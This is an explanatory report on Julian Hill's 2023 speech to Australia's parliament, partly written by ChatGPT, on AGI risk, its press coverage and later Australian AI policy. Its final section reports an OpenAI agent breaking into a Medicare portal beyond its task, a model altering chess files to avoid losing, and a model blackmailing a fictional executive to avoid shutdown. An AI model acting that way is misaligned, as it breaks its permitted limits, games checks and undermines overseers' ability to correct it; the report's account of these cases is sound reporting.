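# Julian Hill's partly ChatGPT-written speech on AI risk in Australia's Parliament (2023)

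## What happened in the House, and which words did ChatGPT write?

On 6 February 2023 Julian Hill, a Labor member of Australia's House of Representatives, gave a 20-minute speech, mostly about the risks of artificial intelligence. A few minutes in, he told the House that ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, had written the passage he had just read out. He then read a second passage and said ChatGPT had written that too. Taipei Times (2023) cautiously described the speech as the first in the Australian parliament to be partly written by ChatGPT. The chatbot wrote about 460 of the nearly 3,000 words. Hill's gravest warnings, about losing control of AI and about mass destruction, were not in the passages ChatGPT wrote, though some headlines later credited it with the whole speech.

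### The member and the chatbot

Hill was a backbencher representing the Melbourne electorate of Bruce. He held no ministerial post, so he was not announcing government policy. He said in the speech that he chaired "the defence committee". His main subject was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He called ChatGPT a significant step towards AGI, though it was not AGI itself in early 2023.

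The chatbot was then about ten weeks old. It ran on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict, and so to produce, text. A user types a request, called a prompt, and the program writes an answer. OpenAI (2022) launched it as a free research preview to collect users' feedback. According to the launch post, human trainers first wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative answers by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train the model to give answers that people preferred. OpenAI admitted in the same post that ChatGPT sometimes produced plausible but wrong answers, and that it was often wordy and overused certain phrases.

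Intermedium's *Other government ICT and digital news* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and that an opposition backbencher, Aaron Violi, had also used it for part of a speech on the same day as Hill.

### The speech in order

The full text is in Hansard (2023), the official, lightly edited record of what members say in parliament. Hill rose at 15:30 in the Address-in-Reply, the debate on the Governor-General's opening speech, in which members may speak on almost any subject. He began with his government's achievements: more than 60 bills passed, a higher minimum wage, cheaper child care, and a coming referendum on an Indigenous Voice to Parliament. He then said he wanted to comment on "an issue of recent and growing public concern" and went straight into a passage about students who use AI to cheat, with nothing in the wording to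 show that ChatGPT had written it.

Hill immediately added, "In fact, no human wrote that." The night before, he had asked ChatGPT to summarise, "in 90 seconds", some "recent media reports about students using artificial intelligence in Australia to cheat", and to explain why they worried teachers. He thought it had done "a pretty good job". After raising AGI as the subject that needed thought, he gave a balanced account of what it might bring Australia, beginning "To be clear". He then admitted that ChatGPT had written that passage too.

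Hill then joked that he probably hadn't breached any standing orders (the House's rules of procedure) and that someone would surely tell him if he had. He said he would not recommend the practice or continue it himself, but the opposition might find it useful for asking ChatGPT what it stood for, whether climate change was real, or which of its 22 energy policies it should have kept. He then said he had a serious point to make and spent the remaining two thirds of his time on AGI. Keith Pitt, an opposition member, interjected near the end, when Hill said that his side believed in listening to the science. Pitt gave the next speech, starting at 15:50, in which he thanked his campaign volunteers, talked at length about a dam in Queensland, and did not mention AI.

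A word count of the Hansard text gives the following division. The last column follows Hill's own statements, and the longer sections are rounded.

| Part of the speech | Words | Author, by Hill's account |
|---|---|---|
| Government's record and plans | 420 | Hill |
| Students cheating with AI | 185 | ChatGPT |
| First reveal | 80 | Hill |
| Benefits and risks of AGI | 275 | ChatGPT |
| Second reveal, standing orders, jokes | 195 | Hill |
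| Existential risk and the case for acting | 470 | Hill, drawing on an article |
| Policy areas one by one, requests, close | 1,350 | Hill |

ChatGPT wrote about 15 per cent of the speech, or 18 per cent if you exclude the opening on the government's record. All of its text is in the first third.

### How far the division can be trusted

No copy of Hill's exchange with ChatGPT has surfaced, so the only evidence of which words the chatbot wrote is what he told the House. Hill (2023) also posted the AI part of the speech on his website, but that text is evidently the Hansard transcript with the opening removed, so it isn't independent evidence. It repeats Hansard's misspelling "ChatGTP" and includes Hill's retort to Pitt's interjection, which could not have been in a script written in advance.

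Running the prompts again would not show which words ChatGPT wrote either. OpenAI warned at the launch that the same prompt, tried several times, could produce different answers, and it has since replaced the model.

Some details do fit Hill's story. He asked for 90 seconds of text and read out 185 words, then asked for two minutes and read out 275. Those are plausible lengths at a slow speaking pace, which suggests he read the answers more or less whole. The second passage is also repetitive in the way OpenAI had described. Its last paragraph calls for "a responsible approach to its development and implementation" at the start and again at the end.

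Hill probably still made small changes to ChatGPT's text. "This is causing concern, understandable concern, for teachers" sounds like a speaker adding emphasis as he reads, and he may have added "To be clear" to lead into the second passage. The exact wording of the second prompt is also uncertain. In Hansard, Hill says he asked for "the risks to Australia" from AGI, while Taipei Times quoted the prompt as asking for "the risks and benefits". The newspaper's version better matches the answer, which opens with benefits, and Hill was probably paraphrasing as he spoke.

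Style alone does not show which words Hill wrote. ChatGPT's second passage contains the words "AGI has the potential to revolutionise", with "many industries" as the object. A few minutes later, the same words open a sentence in the part Hill claimed as his own, with "our world" as the object. He told the House that he had not asked ChatGPT about that part, and no evidence contradicts him. The phrase is common, and he had just read it aloud.

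### What ChatGPT wrote about

The passage on cheating makes a few general points. Software that writes essays is becoming easier for students to get. Students who use it skip the learning and gain an unfair advantage over their classmates, and teachers may not be able to detect it. Critical thinking may suffer, so teachers will have to change how they teach and assess.

ChatGPT wrote that AGI could bring efficiency, lower costs and better decisions to health care, transport and finance, as well as economic growth. It then warned that machines might take over people's jobs and that biased systems might discriminate in hiring and lending. It also warned that it might be unclear who is responsible when an algorithm does harm, and that malicious people might use AGI for cyberattacks and disinformation. It proposed regulation, oversight and retraining for workers as remedies.

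Almost nothing on that list depends on AGI. A bank can discriminate with a simple scoring program, and disinformation campaigns don't need human-level AI. ChatGPT answered a question about a hypothetical technology with the standard worries about existing ones. Its 460 words don't mention AI escaping human control, weapons of mass destruction or human extinction. The prompt may explain part of this, since a request for two minutes on the risks "to Australia" could easily lead to a summary of domestic policy.

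### The news reports ChatGPT could not have read

Hill's first prompt asked for a summary of "recent media reports", but ChatGPT could not look them up in February 2023. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT?*, a help page describing this early version, said that the chatbot was "not connected to the internet" and had limited knowledge of events after 2021. According to the launch post, the underlying model finished training in early 2022. ChatGPT did not yet exist, so the training data could not have included reports of students cheating with it.

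Later updates had not changed this by the time Hill typed his request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* record an upgrade on 30 January 2023, a week before the speech, which improved the model's "factuality and mathematical capabilities", but they do not mention access to news. OpenAI first offered browsing on 23 March 2023, as an experimental add-on for people on a waiting list. Its announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, said that language models could learn only from their training data, which could be out of date. OpenAI did not tell paying subscribers that ChatGPT was no longer limited to data from before September 2021 until 27 September 2023.

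The passage's first sentence, that there have recently been media reports of students in Australia using AI to cheat, restates the prompt as fact and adds only the words "in their exams". The passage includes no dates and no names of newspapers, schools or universities. It refers only to "smart software" and never mentions ChatGPT, which Hill said had set off an "explosion of articles" in recent weeks. The text is serviceable as an explanation of why teachers might worry, and perhaps that is what Hill meant by a pretty good job. But it has no content as a summary of the news, and Hill did not point this out to the House.

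OpenAI said ChatGPT had "limited" knowledge after 2021, so updates may have given the model some later information, but none appears in what Hill read out.

### The article behind the gravest lines

Hill named a human source for the serious part of the speech. He said he had spent time over the summer talking with leading researchers and was drawing the rest of his remarks from "an article by Wim Naude and Otto Barten". Naudé is an economist. Barten is an engineer and data scientist who founded the Amsterdam-based Existential Risk Observatory.

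Hill gave no title, but judging by the shared wording, the piece is almost certainly *Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay published on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, to which Barten has contributed. The essay mentions that NASA had "just completed" its test of crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid. The crash was in September 2022, so the text was at most a few months old when Hill used it.

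| Subject | The essay | Hill's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" | "annihilate, or permanently and drastically curtail, the potential of intelligent life on earth" |
| Other dangers | "solar flares, super-volcanic eruptions, high-mortality pandemics" | "super volcanoes, nuclear devastation, solar flares or high-mortality pandemics" |
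| Control in time | "If humans manage to control AGI before this happens" | "If humans managed to control AGI before an intelligence explosion" |
| Loss of control | "the unlikelihood that humans will be able to control an AGI/ASI" | "the 'unlikelihood' that humans will be able to control AGI" |
| Misuse | "a malevolent actor may use AI to enslave the rest of humanity" | "a malevolent actor may harness AGI for mass destruction" |
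| Treaties | "perhaps comparable to nuclear non-proliferation or negotiating international climate agreements" | "directly comparable to the decades-long efforts on nuclear nonproliferation" |
| Urgency | "it is crucial to start now" | "we have to start now" |

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The essay's definition is a quotation whose wording goes back to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, a system more intelligent than people. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in AI ability that would begin once AI systems could improve themselves, with each improvement making the next one easier. According to the essay, the chance of control comes before that point, because events might then move too fast for anyone to intervene. Hill also spoke of an AGI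 whose "goals and motivations are not aligned with our own". Researchers use the term alignment for making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, and the essay describes this problem as unsolved.

Hill began borrowing from Naudé and Barten one paragraph before he named them, with the definition of existential risk and the list of other dangers.

Hill also changed what he took from the essay, in which the malevolent actor might use AI to enslave everyone else "or even worse". He replaced enslavement with mass destruction, an outcome parliaments already know from debates about weapons. The phrase became the best-known line of the speech, and Taipei Times quoted it in its opening sentence. It appears in neither ChatGPT's passages nor the essay, so Hill seems to have chosen the words himself.

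Hill's comparison with treaties is firmer than the essay's. The essay calls worldwide regulation of computer hardware "perhaps" comparable to nuclear and climate diplomacy. In the speech, "many think" that collective action on AGI in general is "directly" comparable. Hill also describes the doubters differently. In the essay, they question whether anyone can build AGI or whether it would threaten humanity's existence, and some of them argue that science understands the human brain too poorly. In the speech, they are optimists who expect people to find a way to manage the danger.

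Elsewhere, Hill was milder than his source. The essay cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has a one in ten chance of causing human extinction within a hundred years. It also states that an AI would be more likely to wipe out humanity by accident than on purpose. Hill used neither point, and he warned his listeners that "existential" was a strong word and sounded alarmist.

However, the essay does not account for "the rest" of his remarks. Its wording appears in four paragraphs of the speech, about 470 words, and many of the sentences there are Hill's own. The long section that follows has no counterpart in the essay. In it, Hill went through defence, foreign affairs, trade, employment, the arts, health, transport, law, cybersecurity and domestic security, and gave a hope and a fear for each, such as an AGI that coordinates road traffic safely and a hacker who seizes every networked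 vehicle at once. He kept referring to a "benefits column" and a "risks column", so he may have been speaking from a table, though he did not tell the House who had drawn it up.

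## How did the press report it, and what did it get wrong?

Paul Karp reported the speech for Guardian Australia on the day Hill gave it, and the foreign reports that followed drew heavily on his article. Karp described the speech as "part-written" by ChatGPT and said its most serious warnings were in the sections Hill wrote, and Hansard confirms both points.

Taipei Times printed a shortened version the next day in nearly the same words. It kept the labels that distinguished Hill's words from ChatGPT's, such as "In another section written by ChatGPT" and "In sections he wrote". Two other outlets, the Indian broadcaster NDTV and the Russian state outlet Sputnik, rewrote the story and dropped those labels. NDTV's *Australian Lawmaker Says AI Could Cause "Mass Destruction" In Speech Written By ChatGPT* (2023) credited the Guardian. Sputnik's *Artificial Intelligence Could Cause 'Nuclear Devastation,'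 Australian MP Warns in AI-Written Speech* (2023) appeared about seven hours after Hill finished speaking and did not mention the Guardian.

The NDTV and Sputnik articles share whole sentences, including one that ends "students cheating, disinformation, and uncontrollable military applications, among other challenges". One probably copied from the other, or both copied from another rewrite of the story. Neither is simply a copy of the other, though, because only NDTV printed Hill's prompts and only Sputnik printed his list of other global dangers.

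In Australia, Cameron Sinclair covered the speech in a paragraph of Intermedium's news round-up on 7 February. The four reports differ as follows.

| Report | How much ChatGPT wrote | Who warned of job losses and discrimination | First in Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taipei Times | "part-written" | ChatGPT | "believed to be" |
| NDTV | "written" in the headline, "part-written" in the text | Hill | "believed to be" |
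| Sputnik | "AI-written" in the headline, "part-written" in the text | Hill | stated as fact |
| Sinclair | "partially written" | Hill | "first (known) use", by two MPs |

### "Mass destruction" in a speech "written by ChatGPT"

NDTV's headline credits ChatGPT with the whole speech, though the chatbot wrote only about 15 per cent of it. The headline also implies that ChatGPT wrote the "mass destruction" warning. In Hansard, Hill uses that phrase three sentences after telling the House that he hadn't asked ChatGPT about that part.

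The headline also leaves out the human culprit. Hill said that "a malevolent actor" might harness AGI for mass destruction, but in the headline AI itself "could cause" it. NDTV's own text, where AI "could be harnessed", is closer to the speech and also keeps "part-written".

The Taipei Times version opens by saying that Hill used a "speech part-written by ChatGPT to warn that AI could be harnessed" for mass destruction. The mistake could easily have come from wording like this. The sentence is accurate, but a hurried reader could attribute the warning to ChatGPT, and dropping "part" from a headline gives NDTV's version.

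The headline credits ChatGPT with Hill's most alarming line, while the body of both rewrites makes the opposite error and attributes ChatGPT's most ordinary lines to Hill. NDTV and Sputnik report Hill's first reveal, about the cheating passage, but leave out his second. NDTV writes that Hill "cautioned about the potential for job loss" and praised what AI could do for health care, transport and finance, but ChatGPT wrote both passages.

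Even the more careful version blurs the line between Hill's words and ChatGPT's a little. Its second sentence has Hill calling for a white paper or inquiry into the "risks and benefits" of AI, which he did ask for, but in Hansard the quoted phrase appears only in ChatGPT's second passage. That sentence also lists the harms he feared, two of which, student cheating and discrimination, came up only in the chatbot's text. Hill read those words to the House and did not disown them, so the summary is a fair account of what he said there, but it is less helpful to anyone who wants to know what he thought.

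The list ends with "uncontrollable military applications", a phrase that does not appear in Hansard. The closest passage is Hill's fear of an adversary with AGI acting "without being restrained by globally agreed norms". The Taipei Times clearly presented the phrase as a reporter's summary, but Sinclair put the whole list in quotation marks, as if Hill had said it.

None of the four reports mentions Wim Naudé and Otto Barten, whose essay Hill had named as his source. The Taipei Times best separated Hill's words from ChatGPT's, but it quotes a sentence about controlling AGI before an intelligence explosion under the label "In sections he wrote", and half of that sentence comes from the essay.

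### "Nuclear devastation"

Sputnik wrongly reported in its headline that Hill had warned AI could cause "nuclear devastation". He used the phrase when listing other dangers that specialists in existential risk study, and told the House that AGI was "increasingly topping their list of worries".

Sputnik's article contradicts its headline. It quotes the list almost in full and says scientists rank AI ahead of the other risks, including nuclear devastation, which means the two are separate entries. The article's wording is slightly firmer than Hill's "increasingly", but it gets the order right.

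Hill's only other nuclear reference in the part of the speech about AGI was his comparison with non-proliferation efforts. Perhaps someone at Sputnik combined "mass destruction" with the list, since the phrase usually brings nuclear weapons to mind. The headline misidentified the danger, the author, and the technology Hill was talking about.

### AGI shortened to AI

Hill's subject was AGI, and he put the text on his website under the title *Artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, but the reports mostly wrote "AI". NDTV and Sputnik both wrote that AI has the potential to "transform warfare as we know it". In the Hansard version of that sentence, Hill said that the military applications of AI were already well known and that AGI could transform warfare. Both outlets left out the first point and applied his claim about AGI to AI.

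For most newspaper readers in February 2023, "AI" meant ChatGPT and programs like it. Shortening "AGI" to "AI" therefore made Hill's warning about a system that might exist one day read as a warning about a chatbot that was already available. Hill explained the difference that same week to Alan Kohler, a columnist at The New Daily. He said ChatGPT was "like the canary in the coal mine" and that the real issue was the potential for AGI.

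However, the newspapers may not have introduced the "AI" in the most quoted line. The Taipei Times quotes Hill as saying "a malevolent actor may harness AI for mass destruction", while Hansard has "AGI". The press quotations differ from Hansard in many small ways and are nearly always shorter. For example, they lack "understandable concern" and have "every field" where Hansard has "every conceivable field". This would make sense if reporters were working from a script that Hill's office had sent out and Hill had added words as he spoke.

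Naudé and Barten's essay offers some support for this. The essay and the press quotations both have "If humans manage to control AGI", where Hansard has "managed". Both also have a malevolent actor who may use "AI". A reporter who was just tidying up spoken English would be unlikely to match the essay's wording twice. Two short matches could still be chance, and no script has surfaced. But if there was one, it probably had "AI" in the second passage, and Hill changed the word as he read.

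Hill did not always distinguish existing AI from AGI either. In the part of the speech on the arts, he mentioned deepfakes and image generators, which already existed, then referred in the next sentence to "AGI enhancement of artistic creativity".

### Was it the first in Australia?

Hill's speech was not even the first that day to include text written by ChatGPT. Hansard records that at 12:21, a little over three hours before Hill spoke, the Liberal MP Aaron Violi moved a motion on the digital economy in the Federation Chamber, the House's second debating chamber for less contested business. He read out two sentences praising the previous government, which his own party had led. "This may be a first for federal parliament," he said, then told members that ChatGPT had written the paragraph.

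The passage is about 40 words long. It credits the old government with "significant contributions" to the digital economy and adds that "these initiatives" had paved the way for a bright future, but names none. The next speaker, Labor's Jerome Laxale, told members that no chatbot had written any of his speech.

The claim that Hill was first came from the press, not from Hill. Sputnik changed "believed to be the first" to "first-ever". Sinclair was more careful: he named both MPs, wrote of the first "known" use in an Australian parliament, and noted that a British MP had done the same in December. Hill, however, read out more than ten times as much ChatGPT text as Violi did.

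No earlier case has come to light in the Senate or in a state or territory parliament. There was little time for one, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only on 30 November 2022. According to Sinclair's list of sitting dates, no state or territory parliament sat in 2023 before the week of Hill's speech. Those of Victoria, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory returned that week, and the others returned later. Before that week, the only opportunity was in the last sittings of 2022, when the federal House, for example, met on 1 December.

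Searching Hansard from those few days for the word "ChatGPT" would find only members who said they had used it. Nothing in the wording of Hill's own first passage revealed the use of ChatGPT, so a search could miss a member who used it without saying so. The most anyone can claim is the first known use, and on the evidence of Hansard that was Violi's.

### What commentators and politicians made of it

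The fullest response came from Kohler, a financial journalist who also presents finance on ABC news. In his 9 February column in The New Daily, he called the speech "partly written" by ChatGPT. He compared the chatbot to a live picture of a coffee pot that someone had shown him thirty years earlier, when he was editing a newspaper and had never seen the internet. Seeing it had convinced him that classified advertising would leave newspapers, and he thought ChatGPT signalled a similar upheaval.

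Hill had compared AGI with climate change to argue that countries could and should act together. Kohler liked the comparison but drew the opposite lesson. He argued that 26 years of climate meetings since the Kyoto Protocol had achieved very little, and that talks on AI would achieve as little. Countries, above all China and the United States, were competing over the technology and would not believe each other's promises to hold back. He added that a national government could not stop ChatGPT from writing school essays. It could only try to block the service at the border, which was very difficult for any government but China's.

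Kohler noted that Australia belonged to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which grew out of the G7, but he thought the group's programme on topics such as data governance and the future of work had none of Hill's urgency. He concluded that AI should be regulated, as Hill argued, "but it won't be", and that people should prepare for the consequences.

Kohler's argument is strongest against a worldwide agreement, where rivalry and distrust are obstacles. It is weaker against most of what Hill asked for, because Australia could produce a white paper or set up an expert or parliamentary inquiry without waiting for China or the United States. The example of school essays also concerns a product already on sale, while Hill wanted governments to think about systems that nobody had yet built. Kohler was aware of that distinction and described AGI as a far more advanced level of AI.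 But a few paragraphs later he made the newspapers' mistake in reverse, calling Bard, Google's new rival to ChatGPT, a "conversational AGI service".

The Guardian returned to the subject with a quiz in which readers had to tell MPs' speeches from ChatGPT's. The quiz followed naturally from Hill's trick, but it tested only whether people could spot a chatbot's style, whereas Hill had told the House that his serious point was about AGI.

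Otherwise there seems to have been little reaction. No AI researcher comments on the speech in any of these reports. Kohler quoted one, Christopher Manning of Stanford University, but Manning had been speaking to another newspaper about regulation in general. He thought AI should be regulated, but that rules were hard to write while the technology was moving so fast.

The opposition did not respond to the speech in the House that afternoon, apart from Keith Pitt's interjection about science. It responded more clearly in June 2023, when members debated a later motion of Hill's on AI. In her speech *Artificial Intelligence*, the Liberal MP Jenny Ware backed his view that governments should take the initiative. She wanted more attention to the technology's benefits and complained that Labor had not appointed a minister for the digital economy. Violi had made the same complaint in February, just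 after reading out his paragraph from ChatGPT.

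## What did the speech warn of and ask for, and what came of it?

Once the jokes were over, Hill set out an argument that depends less on AGI being near than on governments being slow. It has five steps:

1. AI may come to surpass human intelligence.
2. Its goals may then differ from people's, and it could do great harm in pursuing them.
3. People would be unlikely to control such a system, or a hostile actor might use it for mass destruction.
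4. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, or whether it will, but states need decades to agree on how to handle a danger of this kind.
5. Governments should therefore start the policy work now.

The conclusion rests mostly on the fourth step. Hill conceded that the "certainty and timing" of AGI were in question, and one of the nine questions he wanted studied was how likely AGI was to be achieved at all. If an agreement takes thirty years to reach, a listener who expected AGI in thirty years could still have accepted his conclusion. But the comparison with nuclear treaties is imperfect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima, and the diplomats who negotiated it knew what a bomb was and what it took to make one. Nobody in 2023 could describe an AGI in that detail.

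Hill gave the least support for the third step, though it needs the most. He said that people "far cleverer than me" worried about control, but he didn't explain why. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the essay he was drawing on, gives reasons. An intelligence explosion might be too fast to stop, and there would be no "fire alarm" beforehand. Writing goals directly into such a system also looks dangerous, because it might follow a badly worded goal literally. In the standard thought experiment, a machine told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has suggested leaving an AI unsure of its goal, so that it has to learn from people and defer to them.

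The dangers in Hill's examples mostly come from what rivals, employers and criminals might do with AI. In defence, he weighed better command and control against the risk that an adversary with AGI "could conquer Australia". In employment, he hoped for "cobots" that work alongside people but feared mass unemployment. In cybersecurity, an AGI might stop attacks faster than any person could, but hackers might take it over while it was running critical infrastructure. Only his health example clearly shows a machine pursuing its goal in a way nobody wanted. He warned that an "untamed" AGI might decide that eliminating the ill and the aged was the best way to achieve its goals.

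### Does AGI top the list of worries?

Hill said that AGI was "increasingly topping" the worries of people who study existential risk. It topped the list of the best-known of them, Toby Ord, who put the risk from AI at one in ten in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Over the same hundred years, he gave engineered pandemics one in 30, nuclear war and climate change about one in 1,000 each, a supervolcano one in 10,000, and an asteroid or comet one in a million. The essay reports Ord's figure for AI as a chance of extinction, but he also counted outcomes in which people survive and permanently lose most of their prospects. He offered all these numbers as rough personal judgements.

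People who choose to study existential risk may be more worried about it than most, so surveys of other groups are a useful check. In 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed machine-learning researchers. About one in six of those they approached replied, 738 in all. The median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be extremely bad, on the scale of human extinction. Grace and her colleagues did not ask how AI compared with other dangers.

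In a 2022 forecasting tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median specialist said 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster said 0.38 per cent. Both figures were higher than the same group's figures for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so even the group that thought the danger small supported Hill's ranking. The size of the danger is far less certain, and Hill wisely gave no number.

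### Is AGI too vague to guide policy?

Some sceptics object to the concept of AGI itself. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that there is no threshold of ability at which AI's effects suddenly change. If a company announced that it had built AGI, they write, policymakers would have nothing to act on, because people define the term in too many ways and because a system's useful or harmful effects depend on how organisations deploy it as well as on what it can do.

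The speech is open to this objection because Hill never defined AGI and used the term to describe a global diplomat, a traffic coordinator and a tool for artists. Without a definition, a government that waited for AGI before acting would not know when to start.

But Hill wanted governments to begin before anyone had built AGI, and an inquiry is a sensible way to test whether a concept is useful. The objection is stronger against a law that applies only to "AGI". Australia's ministers seem to have avoided that problem, because the rules they announced in November 2026 apply to AI models and the companies that make them, whatever the models are called.

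### How the warnings stood in 2026

The best Australian evidence on control comes from a breach of a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June 2026, the agent failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved public and non-public data.

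OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The team emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff found it the following afternoon. The Prime Minister's office did not hear about the email until nine days after OpenAI sent it. According to the email, the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The agent read parts of internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records or kept access to the server.

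This case supports part of Hill's third step, because an AI system did something seriously wrong while pursuing an ordinary request, and its makers took weeks to notice. But the agent was running without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case is little evidence about whether good safeguards would have prevented this. The agent also did not resist any attempt to stop it, whereas Hill was warning about a system that people could not control even if they tried.

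Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. By 25 September, the government was considering mandatory reporting of such breaches, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). The full response came on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that ministers promised a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaking mandatory safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report cyber incidents quickly. They also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by government agencies.

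The review recommended that agencies consider reforming the criminal law, and suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm that the company took no reasonable steps to stop. Hill had raised the same problem in 2023, when he asked whether laws designed for humans would work for "artificial agents" and who would be accountable for what they did. The problem was still unsettled in November 2026, when a reporter asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, and he gave no direct answer.

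The warning about cyberattacks has held up, though later events match ChatGPT's line about malicious users more closely than Hill's about hackers taking over an AGI. In October 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, described AI as an "unprecedented" threat. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reported that foreign governments were using it to hack computer networks. That month, several Australian government websites went down for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language. This also supports Hill's "benefits column", because the researchers wanted the flaws fixed.

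The best measurements of AI's effect on jobs, both from 2025, show less harm than the mass unemployment of Hill's "most dystopian" fear. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found from American payroll records that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other work. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. Jobs and Skills Australia, an agency whose creation Hill listed among his government's achievements at the start of the speech, concluded that generative AI was more likely to change jobs than to replace them. Both studies predate the much stronger models of 2026, so neither can rule out mass unemployment.

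### What Hill asked for

Hill called for "a concerted, serious, urgent policy think" rather than a law. He wanted it to happen within the parliamentary term, which ended with the May 2025 election, and preferably to start in 2023. He suggested five forms it could take, alone or in combination. The fourth was a commission "like the Climate Change Commission", by which he presumably meant Australia's Climate Change Authority or the earlier Climate Commission.

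| Hill's option | Nearest thing that followed | How close it came |
|---|---|---|
| White paper | Discussion paper, June 2023; National AI Plan, December 2025 | The first was on time but mainly asked questions; the second missed the term |
| Expert inquiry | Report on generative AI for the government's science council, March 2023; expert group on AI rules, 2024 | On time, but not about AGI |
| Parliamentary inquiry | House inquiry on AI in education, 2023; Senate inquiry on adopting AI, 2024 | On time, but not about AGI |
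| Standing commission | AI Safety Institute, at work in 2026 | A permanent body inside a department, after the term |
| International collaboration led by Australia | Bletchley Declaration, 2023; agreements with Britain and Canada, 2026 | Australia joined but did not lead |

Hill therefore got his early start, but very little of the early work was about his subject. The House inquiry examined generative AI in schools and universities, which was the topic of ChatGPT's first passage. *Mid winter break*, in the newsletter parliamentoz, listed the inquiry as open for submissions in mid-2023.

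Hill's own party also rejected a proposal very close to his third option. *Labor Greens reject inquiry into artificial intelligence*, an undated media release by Senator James McGrath, reports that Labor and the Greens voted against a joint parliamentary committee on AI. McGrath, a member of the opposition Coalition, wanted the committee to examine threats to sovereignty, national security and jobs, and he accused both parties of sticking their heads "in a bucket of sand". The Senate did set up its own AI committee in March 2024.

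Hill returned to the subject with a motion that members debated on 19 June 2023. Ware supported it, but her reasons for urgency were very different from those in his February speech. She feared Australia would miss out on investment, jobs and growth, and she criticised a budget that gave AI about $20 million a year by moving money within the industry portfolio. She listed privacy, misinformation, national security and displaced workers among the problems for government to manage. She did not mention AGI or loss of control, and she told members they "should not be afraid" of the technology.

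### From discussion paper to regulator

The industry department published a discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, on 1 June 2023, less than four months after the speech. The department asked the public what gaps existing laws left and how the government should fill them. In its interim response in January 2024, the government said it would consider mandatory safeguards for AI in high-risk settings. It proposed ten in September. The Senate committee went further in November 2024 and recommended a dedicated law covering high-risk uses across the economy.

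The government then changed course with its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied mainly on existing laws and regulators. Charlton defended that choice in *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in mid-2026 as assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. He argued that it meant "faster rules" because existing regulators already understood their sectors. He stressed that the new AI Safety Institute worked with regulators "without being a regulator itself".

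The institute comes closest to what Hill meant by institutionalising the topic. Led by Kate Conroy, it tests advanced models, advises regulators and represents Australia's interests in international AI safety work. One early project, with the research organisation Gradient Institute, examines what can go wrong when thousands of AI agents interact. Another, led by the national science agency CSIRO, covers alignment, including how people can oversee very capable systems.

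Charlton told his audience that the time to act was while failures were still confined to the testing lab. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an unreleased, internal OpenAI system, and the server it entered was real. By November the government had decided that it needed a separate AI regulator after all, with the institute doing the safety assessments. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people who could test the models and investigate serious incidents.

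Alan Kohler forecast that regulation would not come. Almost four years later, Australia still has no dedicated AI safety law, though ministers plan to introduce one in 2027.

### Did the speech change policy?

Most of these steps came after the speech, but it did not necessarily cause them. Australia's Chief Scientist, Cathy Foley, was already urging action on AI in January 2023, and ChatGPT was giving every government a reason to look at the subject. The discussion paper would very plausibly have appeared without Hill's speech.

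The June debate is the only result that clearly traces back to Hill, since he moved the motion. It followed from his continued interest in AI, and there is no clear evidence that the February speech led to it. A submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry later cited him, which suggests that at least one person outside the federal parliament found him useful, but doesn't show that he influenced a minister.

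Charlton's speech resembles Hill's most closely. Charlton said that the defining question was whether humans would remain in control, and he warned that by the time the evidence was undeniable, the chance to get ahead of the danger might have passed. Hill had made the same argument for starting early. But Charlton does not mention Hill, and he had evidence that did not exist in February 2023. In one test he described, a model losing at chess altered the files that stored the positions of the pieces. In another, a simulation, a model facing shutdown blackmailed a fictional executive in 96 per cent of trials. Many people had also made the same argument by then, so Charlton could easily have arrived at it without Hill.

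The evidence that the Medicare breach changed policy is much stronger. The government commissioned the rapid review because of the breach, and Albanese presented the November measures as a way to prevent a repeat. But Information Age wrote that the breach gave the government "more fuel" for legislation, which suggests that there was already some pressure to legislate.

Hill joined the ministry in July 2024 as assistant minister for citizenship and multicultural affairs, a post with no responsibility for AI policy.

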